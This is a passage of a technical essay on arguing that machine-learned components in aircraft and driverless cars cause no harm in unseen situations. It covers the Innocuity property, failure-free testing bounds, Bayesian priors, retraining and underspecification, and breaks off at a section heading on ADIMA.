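# Innocuity of Learned Models: Arguing That a Component Will Not Cause Harm in Unseen Situations

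## What does it mean to say that a learned component is innocuous?

Innocuity is an aircraft certification requirement that anything in a product beyond what was asked for must have no unacceptable effect on safety. In conventional software, engineers can usually identify these extra parts, such as a routine that no other part of the program calls. A neural network has no visibly extra parts, and nobody specified in advance how it will respond to each new input. The requirement therefore needs some interpretation before anyone can argue that a network meets it.

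*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose on the runway's centre line after touchdown. A small neural network takes each camera picture of the runway and estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its angle to the runway. A flight management system uses these two numbers to steer. The network was trained on about 179,000 pictures of one simulated runway in the morning, in the afternoon, under overcast skies and at night. On test pictures of the same runway, its squared error was still four to six times as large at night as in the other conditions. A version trained only on morning pictures had an error of 2.3 in the morning and 103 at night.

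Such a network may eventually receive a picture of a runway unlike any in its training data, such as one with patched tarmac or snow along one edge. Paul and colleagues place an input filter in front of the network to block pictures that do not resemble the training data. The filter may still let this picture through, and the network will then return two numbers as usual. Here, *learned component* means the network together with its filter, and more generally any part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from fitting to data.

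Whether two numbers cause harm depends on how they affect the aircraft. Aviation engineers study this in a *safety assessment*, where they identify how each function of a system could fail, work out the effect on the aircraft and its occupants, and set safety objectives to match. A *failure condition* is a condition that has such an effect and to which a failure or error contributes. For the runway system, Paul and colleagues identify loss of steering and incorrect steering as failure conditions and class both as catastrophic. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by aerospace, rail and car engineers, explains how this severity helps determine a *design assurance level*, a letter that indicates how rigorous the development must be. The levels run from E, where a failure has no safety effect, to A, where it may be catastrophic. The runway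 system has level A.

### The three Overarching Properties

In December 2015 the FAA invited specialists to a workshop to look for a small set of general properties behind its many detailed rules for aircraft software and hardware. C. Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center belonged to the group that grew out of it. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, recounts that the group showed a first version to the public in Texas in September 2016, and that opinions ranged from "madder than a wet hen" to "ready and rarin' to go". The group then spent most of two years on criteria for judging whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in those criteria, and the group turned to explicit arguments instead. Even the names moved about: in November 2017, according to Patmos Engineering's *Overarching Properties*, the third property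 was still Acceptability. The wording has stood since April 2019. In slight paraphrase:

- **Intent:** the defined intended behaviour captures, correctly and completely, what the stakeholders need the product to do and not do.
- **Correctness:** the implementation is correct with respect to that defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** if the defined intended behaviour does not require some part of the implementation, that part has no unacceptable impact.

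The *defined intended behaviour* is a written record, typically a set of requirements, and its stakeholders include safety engineers and regulators. An *unacceptable impact* is one that compromises the safety assessment. Holloway informally describes Innocuity as "do no wrong things", where wrong means unsafe.

Holloway separates what the three properties mean from how anyone could know that a product has them. He imagines an Earth with an infallible oracle called Quinn. If Quinn says that a product has all three properties, a regulator there can approve it without knowing who built it or how. On the real Earth, the regulator needs evidence and reasoning, which Holloway's memorandum leaves to later work.

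Holloway explains that a product can contain parts its record does not require because engineers reuse existing items, which often have functions the new product does not need. Suppose a navigation program includes a mathematics library of forty routines but calls only six. The engineers can keep the other thirty-four if they show, for instance, that nothing in the program can ever call them. But Holloway insists that the safety assessment cover the whole implementation, not just the surplus parts, because surplus parts can interact with required ones. For example, an unused routine that reserves memory may leave too little for a routine in use.

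His other reason is derived requirements, the industry's term for requirements that arise from decisions during development and do not refine anything the customer asked for. For example, an engineer might add a timer that restarts the processor whenever the program hangs, but a restart in the last seconds of a landing could be more dangerous than the hang. Such requirements should be recorded so that safety engineers can analyse them, and Innocuity provides a further check that they introduce no danger.

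Correctness and Innocuity cover different conditions, and this difference matters a great deal for learned models. Correctness applies under foreseeable operating conditions, which Holloway's definitions limit to all normal and abnormal conditions known to developers and regulators. The Innocuity statement has no such limit. If nobody foresaw a runway with snow along one edge, a wrong estimate there does not count against Correctness, but the harm it causes can still count against Innocuity. However, Innocuity refers to the safety assessment, which considers "relevant" adverse conditions, so the definitions still require some judgement about what to worry about. Holloway advises that, historically, underestimating the range of conditions has been more dangerous than overestimating it.

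### Three readings for a learned model

The official statement is about *parts*. Wasson and Holloway (2022), in *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)*, break it into three premises: somebody has identified every part that the record does not require, somebody has identified the impact of those parts, and that impact is acceptable. This approach is sensible for the mathematics library but hard to begin for the runway network. Even though the network has only 160 neurons ahead of its two outputs, it is required to compute an angle, and nothing in that requirement corresponds to an individual neuron. For this reason, Paul and colleagues hold that engineers cannot always identify parts of a neural network and trace them to requirements.

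A reading *by behaviour* judges a component by its outputs rather than its parts. FAA (2019) slides lean this way, explaining Innocuity as the absence of extraneous behaviour or, failing that, behaviour that does not compromise safety. Daw, Beecher and colleagues, in *Overarching Properties as means of compliance* (2021), similarly describe it as "safety of unintended behavior". They examine a conventional program, a physics-based model that runs aboard a drone and predicts its motion. They first suppose that the program does only what is on record, then look for ways this could be false. They find known mismatches that the developers have left open, and side effects of how the engineers built the model, such as numerical instability. The safety assessment then has to cover each. One of their premises, which they consider helpful but not essential, is that the program avoids technologies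 that commonly produce unintended behaviour. They count machine learning among these technologies, so the premise is false for a learned component.

The remaining reading is *by probability*, which allows harmful outputs if they are rare enough, and car makers work this way. Delseny and colleagues describe the automotive standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which explicitly allows for situations nobody has anticipated and under which engineers reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. For an automatic emergency brake, they estimate from field data how often rear-end collisions happen without the brake, require the hazardous event to be less probable than that, and calculate how many kilometres of driving data they need to check this. Zamira Daw (University of Stuttgart) and Holloway match this standard to Innocuity in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025).

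The aviation wording arguably permits a probabilistic reading. Only an impact that compromises the safety assessment is unacceptable, and in the procedure that Paul and colleagues follow, the severity of a failure condition determines a numerical limit on how often it may occur. A harmful output rarer than that limit would seem to leave the assessment intact.

To distinguish these claims, let x be an input and f(x) the component's output on it. R(x) is the set of outputs that satisfy the written record, and H(x), the *harm set*, is the set of outputs that would lead to an unacceptable impact. "Output" must cover when an estimate arrives and whether it arrives at all, because a late or missing estimate can also do damage. The input x must include both the picture and the situation in which the camera took it, because the runway network works on a grid of 8 by 16 grey values, and the same grid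 could in principle arise in both a dangerous situation and a safe one.

By behaviour, innocuity then means that f(x) ∉ H(x) for every x. By probability, it means that p is below some tolerable level, where

p = P(f(X) ∈ H(X))

is the probability of harm per use and X is a situation drawn at random from those that occur in service. Anyone who quotes a value of p has to say what one use is (a picture, or a landing?) and which airports and seasons X comes from. If no output is ever harmful, p is zero for every such mixture. A tiny p for one mixture, on the other hand, leaves open what happens in situations that the mixture hardly contains. The reading by parts has no formula of this kind, because f(x) alone does not reveal which pieces of the component produced it.

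### Wrong but harmless, right but harmful

Correctness sometimes implies innocuity. If f(x) ∈ R(x) for every x, and R(x) and H(x) never have an output in common, then f(x) is never in H(x). John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, finds this reasoning behind the traditional approach to aircraft software. In *Scientific Certification* (2007), he explains that engineers carry out the safety analysis on a description of the system, then require the implementation to match the description exactly so that it introduces no new hazards. He writes that DO-178B, the main software standard of the time, was "about correctness, not safety". Wasson and Holloway mention the strictest version, in which engineers who prove the whole implementation correct against complete, formally specified requirements don't need to separate out the surplus parts.

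Both suppositions are doubtful for a learned component. Correctness covers only foreseeable conditions. If the record contains nothing about some x, any output satisfies it, so R(x) is the set of all outputs and overlaps H(x) if any output could do harm. The other supposition, that no permitted output is harmful, belongs to Intent and can fail even where the record is explicit.

An output can be wrong but harmless. Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres left of the centre line, the record allows an error of 0.3 metres, and the network reports 2.5. The estimate violates its requirement, but the autopilot steers only half a metre off the ideal line on a runway perhaps 45 metres wide, and nobody on board notices. Holloway allows for products that have Intent and Innocuity but lack Correctness. Daw, Beecher and colleagues report that software commonly goes into service with known mismatches, such as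 a response slower than specified, once the safety team has analysed and accepted them.

An output can meet its requirement and still do harm, in which case f(x) lies in both R(x) and H(x). Suppose a broken-down truck stands on the centre line. The network reports position and angle perfectly, as the record requires, and the autopilot steers the aircraft towards the centre line and into the truck. Looking out for trucks may be another component's job, but then the record for the whole system should say so. The readings of Innocuity differ on this example. On the reading by parts, Innocuity still holds, because the record required everything the network did, and the failure is one of Intent. On the reading by behaviour, Innocuity fails, because the component did harm. The reading by behaviour is therefore broader than Holloway's statement and covers some of what Intent covers.

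### Why "not harmful" can be easier to show than "correct"

In the example with the half-metre error, the record allows estimates between 1.7 and 2.3 metres. If harm begins only at an error of 4 metres, the harmless estimates cover a range of 8 metres, more than thirteen times as wide. A proof or test that estimates stay within this wider range can succeed even when a proof of correctness fails.

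Showing that a component is innocuous also requires specifying less than showing that it is correct. Engineers can often say what the aircraft must never do, even though nobody can write a formula for the right answer on every possible picture of a runway. Daw, Beecher and colleagues make this point about their drone model and extend it to machine learning. They argue that exact responses are often neither required nor possible, and that "safely bounded responses" are acceptable. Rushby similarly proposes analysing whether the implementation preserves safety, rather than whether it is correct.

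One real case partly supports this. Daw and Holloway report on a neural network that monitors the health of a backup battery aboard an aircraft. Its developers established Innocuity, but they could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because they could not show that their data were representative. However, the monitor had design assurance level D, and Paul and colleagues, some of whom worked on it, note that the consequences of its failure were minor and its operating space was fairly simple. Innocuity is easier to establish when hardly any output can hurt anyone, because H(x) is then nearly empty. The result does not carry over to a level A component that helps steer an aircraft.

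A component that reports no estimate whenever it is unsure will seldom mislead anyone, but it can still cause harm. Rushby observes in *Scientific Certification*, a 2006 talk, that malfunction and unrequested function are generally more serious than loss of function. Yet if the components for all three cameras give no estimate just after touchdown, the flight management system may not find the runway's direction, which Paul and colleagues also class as catastrophic. So H(x) can contain "no answer", and a filter that rejects too many pictures is itself a hazard.

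The harm set therefore depends more on the aircraft than on the network. An estimate that is three degrees off may be harmless when the flight management system compares it with two independent estimates and discards it, but harmful when it is the only estimate. To claim Innocuity for the component, Paul and colleagues had to add a requirement that the flight management system announce a failure when the three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. This requirement changes which outputs can hurt someone without changing the network's weights, so an engineer who moves a proven component into another aircraft has to work out H(x) again.

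### Robustness, and other misreadings

Robustness is different from innocuity, though people often treat them as the same. Delseny and colleagues distinguish two senses of robustness. Global robustness is the ability to perform the intended function despite abnormal or unknown inputs, so it is a kind of correctness under bad conditions. Local robustness means that similar inputs receive equivalent outputs. Local robustness is neither sufficient nor necessary for innocuity. A network that reports "on the centre line, perfectly straight" for every picture is completely locally robust, but it would let an aircraft roll off the side of the runway. A network whose estimates vary sharply between similar pictures is not locally robust, but it does no harm if those estimates stay within the harmless range.

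Daw and Holloway's 2025 paper aims to correct five such misreadings of the Overarching Properties. They deny that the properties introduce fundamentally new concepts, apply only to aviation, or fit a checklist style of approval. They explain that a checklist doesn't fit because an applicant with a new technology has to propose and defend the objectives, while an ordinary applicant negotiates only how to meet objectives that everybody already accepts.

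Daw and Holloway also reject the complaint that the properties are too abstract to be practical, and list more than a dozen case studies in reply. Delseny and colleagues had made a version of this complaint in 2021, writing that the properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until somebody refines them. The two positions are closer than they sound, because in the machine-learning case studies the properties mostly helped engineers find gaps, such as unrepresentative data or a poorly specified range of operating conditions. Finding these gaps is useful, and it is also the sort of refinement that Delseny and colleagues were asking for.

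Daw and Holloway divide questions of robustness and generalisation, which is a model's performance on new data, between Intent and Correctness. How robust a component must be and how well it must generalise are requirements, so they belong to Intent. The tests and analyses that show it meets them belong to Correctness. The last misreading is to equate the properties themselves with familiar attributes like these. Daw and Holloway also warn against defining the properties mathematically in order to automate the arguments before anyone has settled what counts as sufficient reasoning. That caution applies to R(x) and H(x) as well. The symbols separate one claim from another, but engineers still have to find out which outputs belong in H(x). Because the possible inputs are often unbounded, Daw and Holloway hold that an applicant must explain, under Innocuity, how the system stays safe on inputs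 beyond anything in the tests.

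## How much failure-free testing would show that harm is rare?

The most direct way to find out whether harm is rare is to run the component many times and watch for harm. Suppose that the test situations come from the same distribution as the situations in service, that trials do not influence one another, that the component never changes, and that somebody notices every harmful output. Real tests often fall short of the first assumption, but making it shows the most that testing could establish.

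A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so in the probability of harm, p = P(f(X) ∈ H(X)), only the situation X is random. Butler and Finelli describe ordinary software the same way in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA's Langley Research Center. A program is either right or wrong on a given input, and the randomness comes from the environment, which supplies inputs unpredictably.

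### The zero-failure bound

If each trial has probability p of harm, then n independent trials all pass without harm with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely such a clean run becomes, and at some value of p its probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. After n clean trials, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. For example, 3,000 clean trials support a bound of 1 in 1,000. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same bound requires only about 50% more trials. Each tenfold reduction in the bound requires ten times as many trials.

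Here, "95% confidence" means that if p were above 3/n, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. That probability would depend on what the engineer had reason to believe before the test. The true p may be far below 3/n, or even zero, but the clean run alone cannot show this.

For airliners, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the whole operational life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a limit of roughly one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If each hour counts as a trial, the zero-failure bound requires 3 billion failure-free hours. Running continuously, one unit would take about 342,000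 years to complete them, and a thousand units would take about 342 years.

The limit is less strict than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew for 30 years with a system that just met the limit, there would still be about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure of that system, and an aircraft has many such systems. They note that the official figure excluded software faults, but argue that if it comes from a risk analysis, it has to cover every cause of failure, including design mistakes.

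Other published figures differ because they measure slightly different things. Bloomfield and Rushby's 115,000 years is the time one unit takes to run for a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years is the average wait for a single failure under a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission.

### Can faster tests or repairs close the gap?

Butler and Finelli look for ways to shorten the testing time. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces it to 114 years, though they note that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten. Testing faster than real time helps a great deal if the system seldom receives an input. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, 16 days would be enough. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second. At ten a second, the failure probability per input must be no more than 2.8 ×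 10⁻¹⁵ to meet their ten-hour target.

Under the zero-failure bound, engineers would need to test about 10¹⁵ inputs without a failure to support that figure. Computing time may be the lesser problem, because a small network like the one in the runway system can process stored pictures much faster than a camera takes them. The engineers would still need to collect the pictures from real landings and record the aircraft's true position for each. Ten pictures from one second of one landing are nearly identical, so they would not count as ten independent trials. It is more natural to count each landing as one trial, and there are far fewer landings than pictures.

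Repairing faults as they appear would probably also take too long. A *reliability growth model* is a statistical model that uses the times between past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fit one to an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, six stages of repair reduced the failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. But on the fitted curve, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the ten-hour target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. The other programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures optimistically assume that the curve holds far beyond the data.

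Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a military-style command and control system. Its total testing time was 22 times its estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one such fault hardly improves the system, but a product with thousands of them can still fail often.

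### An even chance of surviving as long again

Littlewood and Strigini also approach clean tests from another direction, asking how likely a further clean period is. They use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of p before the test. The results then turn the prior into a *posterior*. With a uniform prior, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the outset. After n clean trials, the probability of n more is

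∫(1 − p)^(2n) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(2n + 1)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. For large n this is barely more than one half. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result in continuous time: after t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving t more is t₀/(t₀ + t). Anyone who starts from this prior and wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must first watch a billion failure-free hours.

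This fits with the zero-failure bound. If p were 3/n, the component would have only a 5% chance of getting through another n trials without a failure. If p were a thirtieth of that, the chance would be about 90%. A failure-free test is consistent with both values, and averaging over all possible values of p gives a chance of about a half.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that a uniform prior is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about what they have built. So they ask how confident an engineer would have to be before testing. Suppose the requirement is a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the system has run for a thousand hours without failure in testing. With one prior that just meets the requirement, the engineer already gives the system a 46% chance of running for a million hours before the test begins, and the test raises it to 50%.

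They argue that the builders of highly reliable software could not know they had succeeded until the product had been in use for a very long time. They do not claim that such software is impossible. One response they discuss is to require less reliability. British nuclear guidance of the time did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. About 30,000 demands without a failure would support that bound, and testing that many is sometimes practical.

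### Driverless cars: 275 million miles, then and now

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock did a similar calculation for driverless cars. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million, the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million. Kalra and Paddock concluded that existing fleets would need tens or hundreds of years to drive far enough, and that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, Peter Ladkin complains that their report mentions neither Butler and Finelli nor Littlewood and Strigini, who had made the argument for aircraft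 more than two decades earlier.

The mileage forecast has turned out to be wrong. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver. But most of the miles in a total like this come from carrying the public, so Kalra and Paddock's point about evidence *before release* still holds.

Waymo's record is also not failure-free. The company reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is a reduction of 82%, which implies that its cars were in roughly 185. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, it reports 55 fewer, a reduction of 95%, which implies about three. These counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. With three events instead of none, the 3 in the formula 3/n becomes about 7.8, so the rate of these serious crashes is at most about 3 per 100 million miles with 95% confidence.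 Waymo's numbers imply a human rate of about 21 per 100 million miles. If the comparison is fair, this is strong evidence that Waymo's average mile was much safer than a human-driven one.

An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The overall figure therefore depends partly on where the cars drove.

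An average can hide problems in particular situations, as events on freeways in November 2026 show. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market. Waymo said that the recent construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

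The good mileage record and the regulator's alarm can both be justified. The mileage bounds the rate of crashes per average mile. A car that drives into a closure and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash count, though it may have passed close to people working on the road. Closures also make up a tiny part of the average mile. In an earlier edition of its analysis, Waymo took its human benchmarks from surface streets, so those benchmarks were not designed to judge freeway driving.

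Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets an active freeway closure once in every million miles. Then 270 million miles would include 270 closures. Even if the cars had handled all of them perfectly, the bound on the probability of harm per closure would be 3/270, or about 1 in 90. The independence assumption is doubtful here as well. Cars that share software tend to make the same mistakes, so three cars entering one closure provide less evidence than three cars entering three different closures. The same is true of three cars that all avoid one closure.

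Matching human drivers may not be enough, either. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that companies wanting to expand have "gotta be magnitudes safer". Bloomfield and Rushby think a plausible target is a death rate 100 or even 1,000 times lower than human drivers have. For a rate 100 times lower, the zero-failure bound rises to 27.5 billion miles, about a hundred times Waymo's total.

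### What prior evidence adds

Engineers seldom start from ignorance. Suppose that after studying a component's design they are 90% sure that p is zero, and that they put the other 10% on p = 1 in 1,000. They then see 3,000 clean trials. If p is zero, such a run is certain, and if p is 1 in 1,000, its probability is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, about 5%. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that p is zero:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.0497) ≈ 0.9945

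So belief rises from 90% to about 99.45%. If the 10% had instead been on p = 1 in 100,000, the component would pass 3,000 trials about 97% of the time, so passing them would raise belief only to about 90.3%. The engineers would need 300,000 clean trials to reach about 99.45%. Passing n trials removes most doubt about failure rates well above 1/n but almost none about rates well below it.

The engineers whose belief barely moved face the smaller risk. They still assign a 9.7% probability to a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, so their average probability of harm is about 1 in a million per trial. In the first case, the remaining doubt is only 0.55%, but the possible harm rate is much higher, so the average is about 5.5 in a million. Whether the remaining doubt matters depends on that possible rate and on how much harm is tolerable. Neither result would be good enough for a catastrophic failure condition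 with a limit of one in a billion.

The initial belief also changes the forecast. With a uniform prior, n clean trials give about an even chance of n more. But if an engineer is 90% sure that p is zero, the probability that all further trials will be clean is at least 90%, however many are run.

The argument then depends on where the 90% comes from. One possible source is the development method's track record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give exactly 90%. But someone would have to know that all eight products met the target, which is the same problem we started with, and that the ninth product is similar enough to the others.

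For ordinary aircraft software, Bloomfield and Rushby base prior confidence on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. They think such understanding is infeasible for learned components, because training shapes their inner workings by experiment and leaves them opaque. If they are right, an engineer can more easily justify a strong prior for the system around the network than for the network itself.

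### Taking the worst prior that fits

Even engineers with good evidence rarely have a full probability distribution for the failure rate. They might be able to defend "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this goal" but have no view about how the remaining 10% is distributed. If they choose a convenient curve for the rest, the conclusion may depend largely on that choice. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by considering every prior consistent with what the engineers can defend and reporting the worst result.

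Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to driverless cars. Let b be the fatality rate per mile that a company wants to rule out exceeding, and let ε be a stricter goal that its engineers aimed for. Before road testing, they believe with probability θ that the car meets the goal. If the car then drives n miles without a death, the worst prior puts θ exactly at ε and all the remaining doubt just above b, where a rate breaks the target but is hardest to detect. The confidence that the true rate is at most b is then at least

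θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Zhao and colleagues set b at the human rate and ε at a hundredth of it. With θ at 90%, the company needs 69 million fatality-free miles for 95% confidence, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. With θ at 10%, it needs 476 million. In both cases, no number of fatality-free miles can support a claim that the rate is below ε, because the engineers have no defensible belief about rates that low.

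Conservative Bayesian inference can also require much more testing than the classical calculation. Showing a death rate 20% below the human rate after 43 deaths takes about 5 billion miles with the classical method and about 79 billion with the conservative one, even with θ at 90%.

Which prior is the most conservative depends on the question. The worst prior puts the doubt just above b when the question is whether the rate exceeds b, but near 1/n when the question is the average probability of harm, as with the 3,000 trials above. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another makes the answer too optimistic. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the worst cases for a further question, the probability that software will run without failure in future.

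### Why each update weakens the evidence

All these calculations concern one fixed function f. Retraining replaces f with another function, and the failure-free trials of the old function are evidence about the new one only to the extent that someone can argue the new one is no worse. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit, and that running the repaired program for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence that the repair has not made it worse. An engineer who changes ten lines of a conventional program can at least try to show that the rest behaves as before, but retraining can change every weight in a network, and therefore its output on any input.

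Zhao and colleagues quantify this. Suppose that version A has driven the 69 million failure-free miles from the example above and is then replaced by version B. If B is certain to be no worse than A, it needs no further miles. If that is 99% certain, B needs about 19 million miles, and if it is 80% certain, B needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed. B needs more in the last case because the calculation for A started from a strong belief that A met its engineering goal. For B, the worst prior allows a 20% chance that it is worse than A and just misses the target, and A's miles do nothing to remove that possibility.

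According to Sataua, for example, Waymo had already paused its freeway service once after similar incidents in May 2026, taken corrective actions, and gradually restored the service from late July. California's regulator found that the cars still entered construction zones after the changes. Reimer also argues that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the 270 million miles.

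Developers can recover some of the evidence by running the new version on recorded inputs from the old one. This works best for a component that only estimates something, like the runway network, and less well for one that steers, because different steering would have led to different pictures. The recordings also lose their value if developers use them for training, or keep adjusting the network until it passes. Even with fresh tests, testing more versions makes it more likely that a bad one passes. If a developer tests twenty versions, each just bad enough to have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

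More of the earlier test record may remain valid if the car has a simple safety mechanism that does not rely on learning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if such a mechanism prevents most accidents, the failure rate of the whole car might stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. They call this only a first approximation, because retraining the network also changes which errors the mechanism has to catch.

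Updates also make it harder to use the most practical scheme for building confidence, which Bloomfield and Rushby call *bootstrapping*. They calculate that, given strong prior confidence, a failure-free test can support a forecast about ten times as long as the test. A new aircraft system might need only 100,000 safe hours in its first year, when few copies are flying, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. The first year's experience then supports the forecast for the second, and so on. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, objects that early users bear more risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree but argue that the initial risk is already tolerable. They also require an argument that future behaviour will be like past behaviour, and say this argument must address software updates, among other things. Developers who retrain a component every month therefore have to make the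 argument again each time.

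## What do test results say about situations unlike the tests?

The zero-failure bound holds only for the distribution from which the test situations were drawn. A *distribution shift* occurs when situations in service come from a different distribution. Engineers then cannot infer anything about service from the bound unless they know how the two distributions differ.

Let P be the distribution of situations in the tests, Q the distribution in service, and B the set of situations in which the component's output is harmful. After n clean trials, P(B) is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. If no situation is more than r times as common in service as in the tests, then

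Q(B) ≤ r · P(B)

and the bound for service is 3r/n. For example, suppose that night landings make up 1% of the tests but half of all landings in service. Then r is 50, and 3,000 clean trials support a bound of 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000. If the tests included no night landings, no finite r exists, and the component could cause harm on every night landing without contradicting a single test result.

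### Two functions that agree on every test

Suppose that testers of a runway network only ever place the aircraft within 3 metres of the centre line. Let x be its true distance to the right of the line, and compare two networks that estimate it:

f(x) = x

g(x) = x − 2 · max(0, x − 3)

f and g give identical estimates whenever x is at most 3, so they get the same score on every test. But when the aircraft is 6 metres to the right of the centre line, g's estimate is that it is on the line. At 10 metres, g's estimate is 4 metres to the left, so the autopilot steers the aircraft further right. A test at 6 metres would distinguish f from g, but no number of tests within 3 metres would.

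Computing g instead of f takes only one extra neuron of the most common type, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Training may rarely produce a function as odd as g, but the test scores do not support that claim about training. Experiments are needed to measure how much trained networks with equal scores differ.

### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. They distinguish this from the better-known problem of misleading training data, which led one network for diagnosing skin lesions to rely on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. If misleading data were the only problem, two networks trained the same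 way should show the same defects.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The pairs β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the predicted peak is about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair and under 5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

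They then trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score hardly predicted its score on the pixelated photographs, so nobody could have used the ordinary test to pick the copies that handled pixelation better. Pixelation lowered average accuracy by 56 points, a far larger effect than the choice of seed. On photographs with altered brightness, the copies differed by only 0.3 points.

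The same pattern appears in much larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, changing only the random seed. The share of words the six versions got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many speakers. The version with the best audiobook score had the worst Common Voice score. All six runs started from the same released weights, so the seed could affect little more than the order of the training examples and which connections were randomly switched off during training. With a decoder four times as large, three versions varied by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

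Ginjala and colleagues mainly study gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, and find that larger and more varied training sets reduce the effect of the seed on those gaps but don't remove it. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to work out how much more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another when results vary between seeds.

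All these experiments measure accuracy, not harm, and a wrong answer can be harmless. But a developer who trains twenty networks and keeps the one with the best test score is not much more likely to get the one that behaves best in situations unlike the tests, and may even get the worst.

### ADIMA: perfect scores and unfamiliar devices

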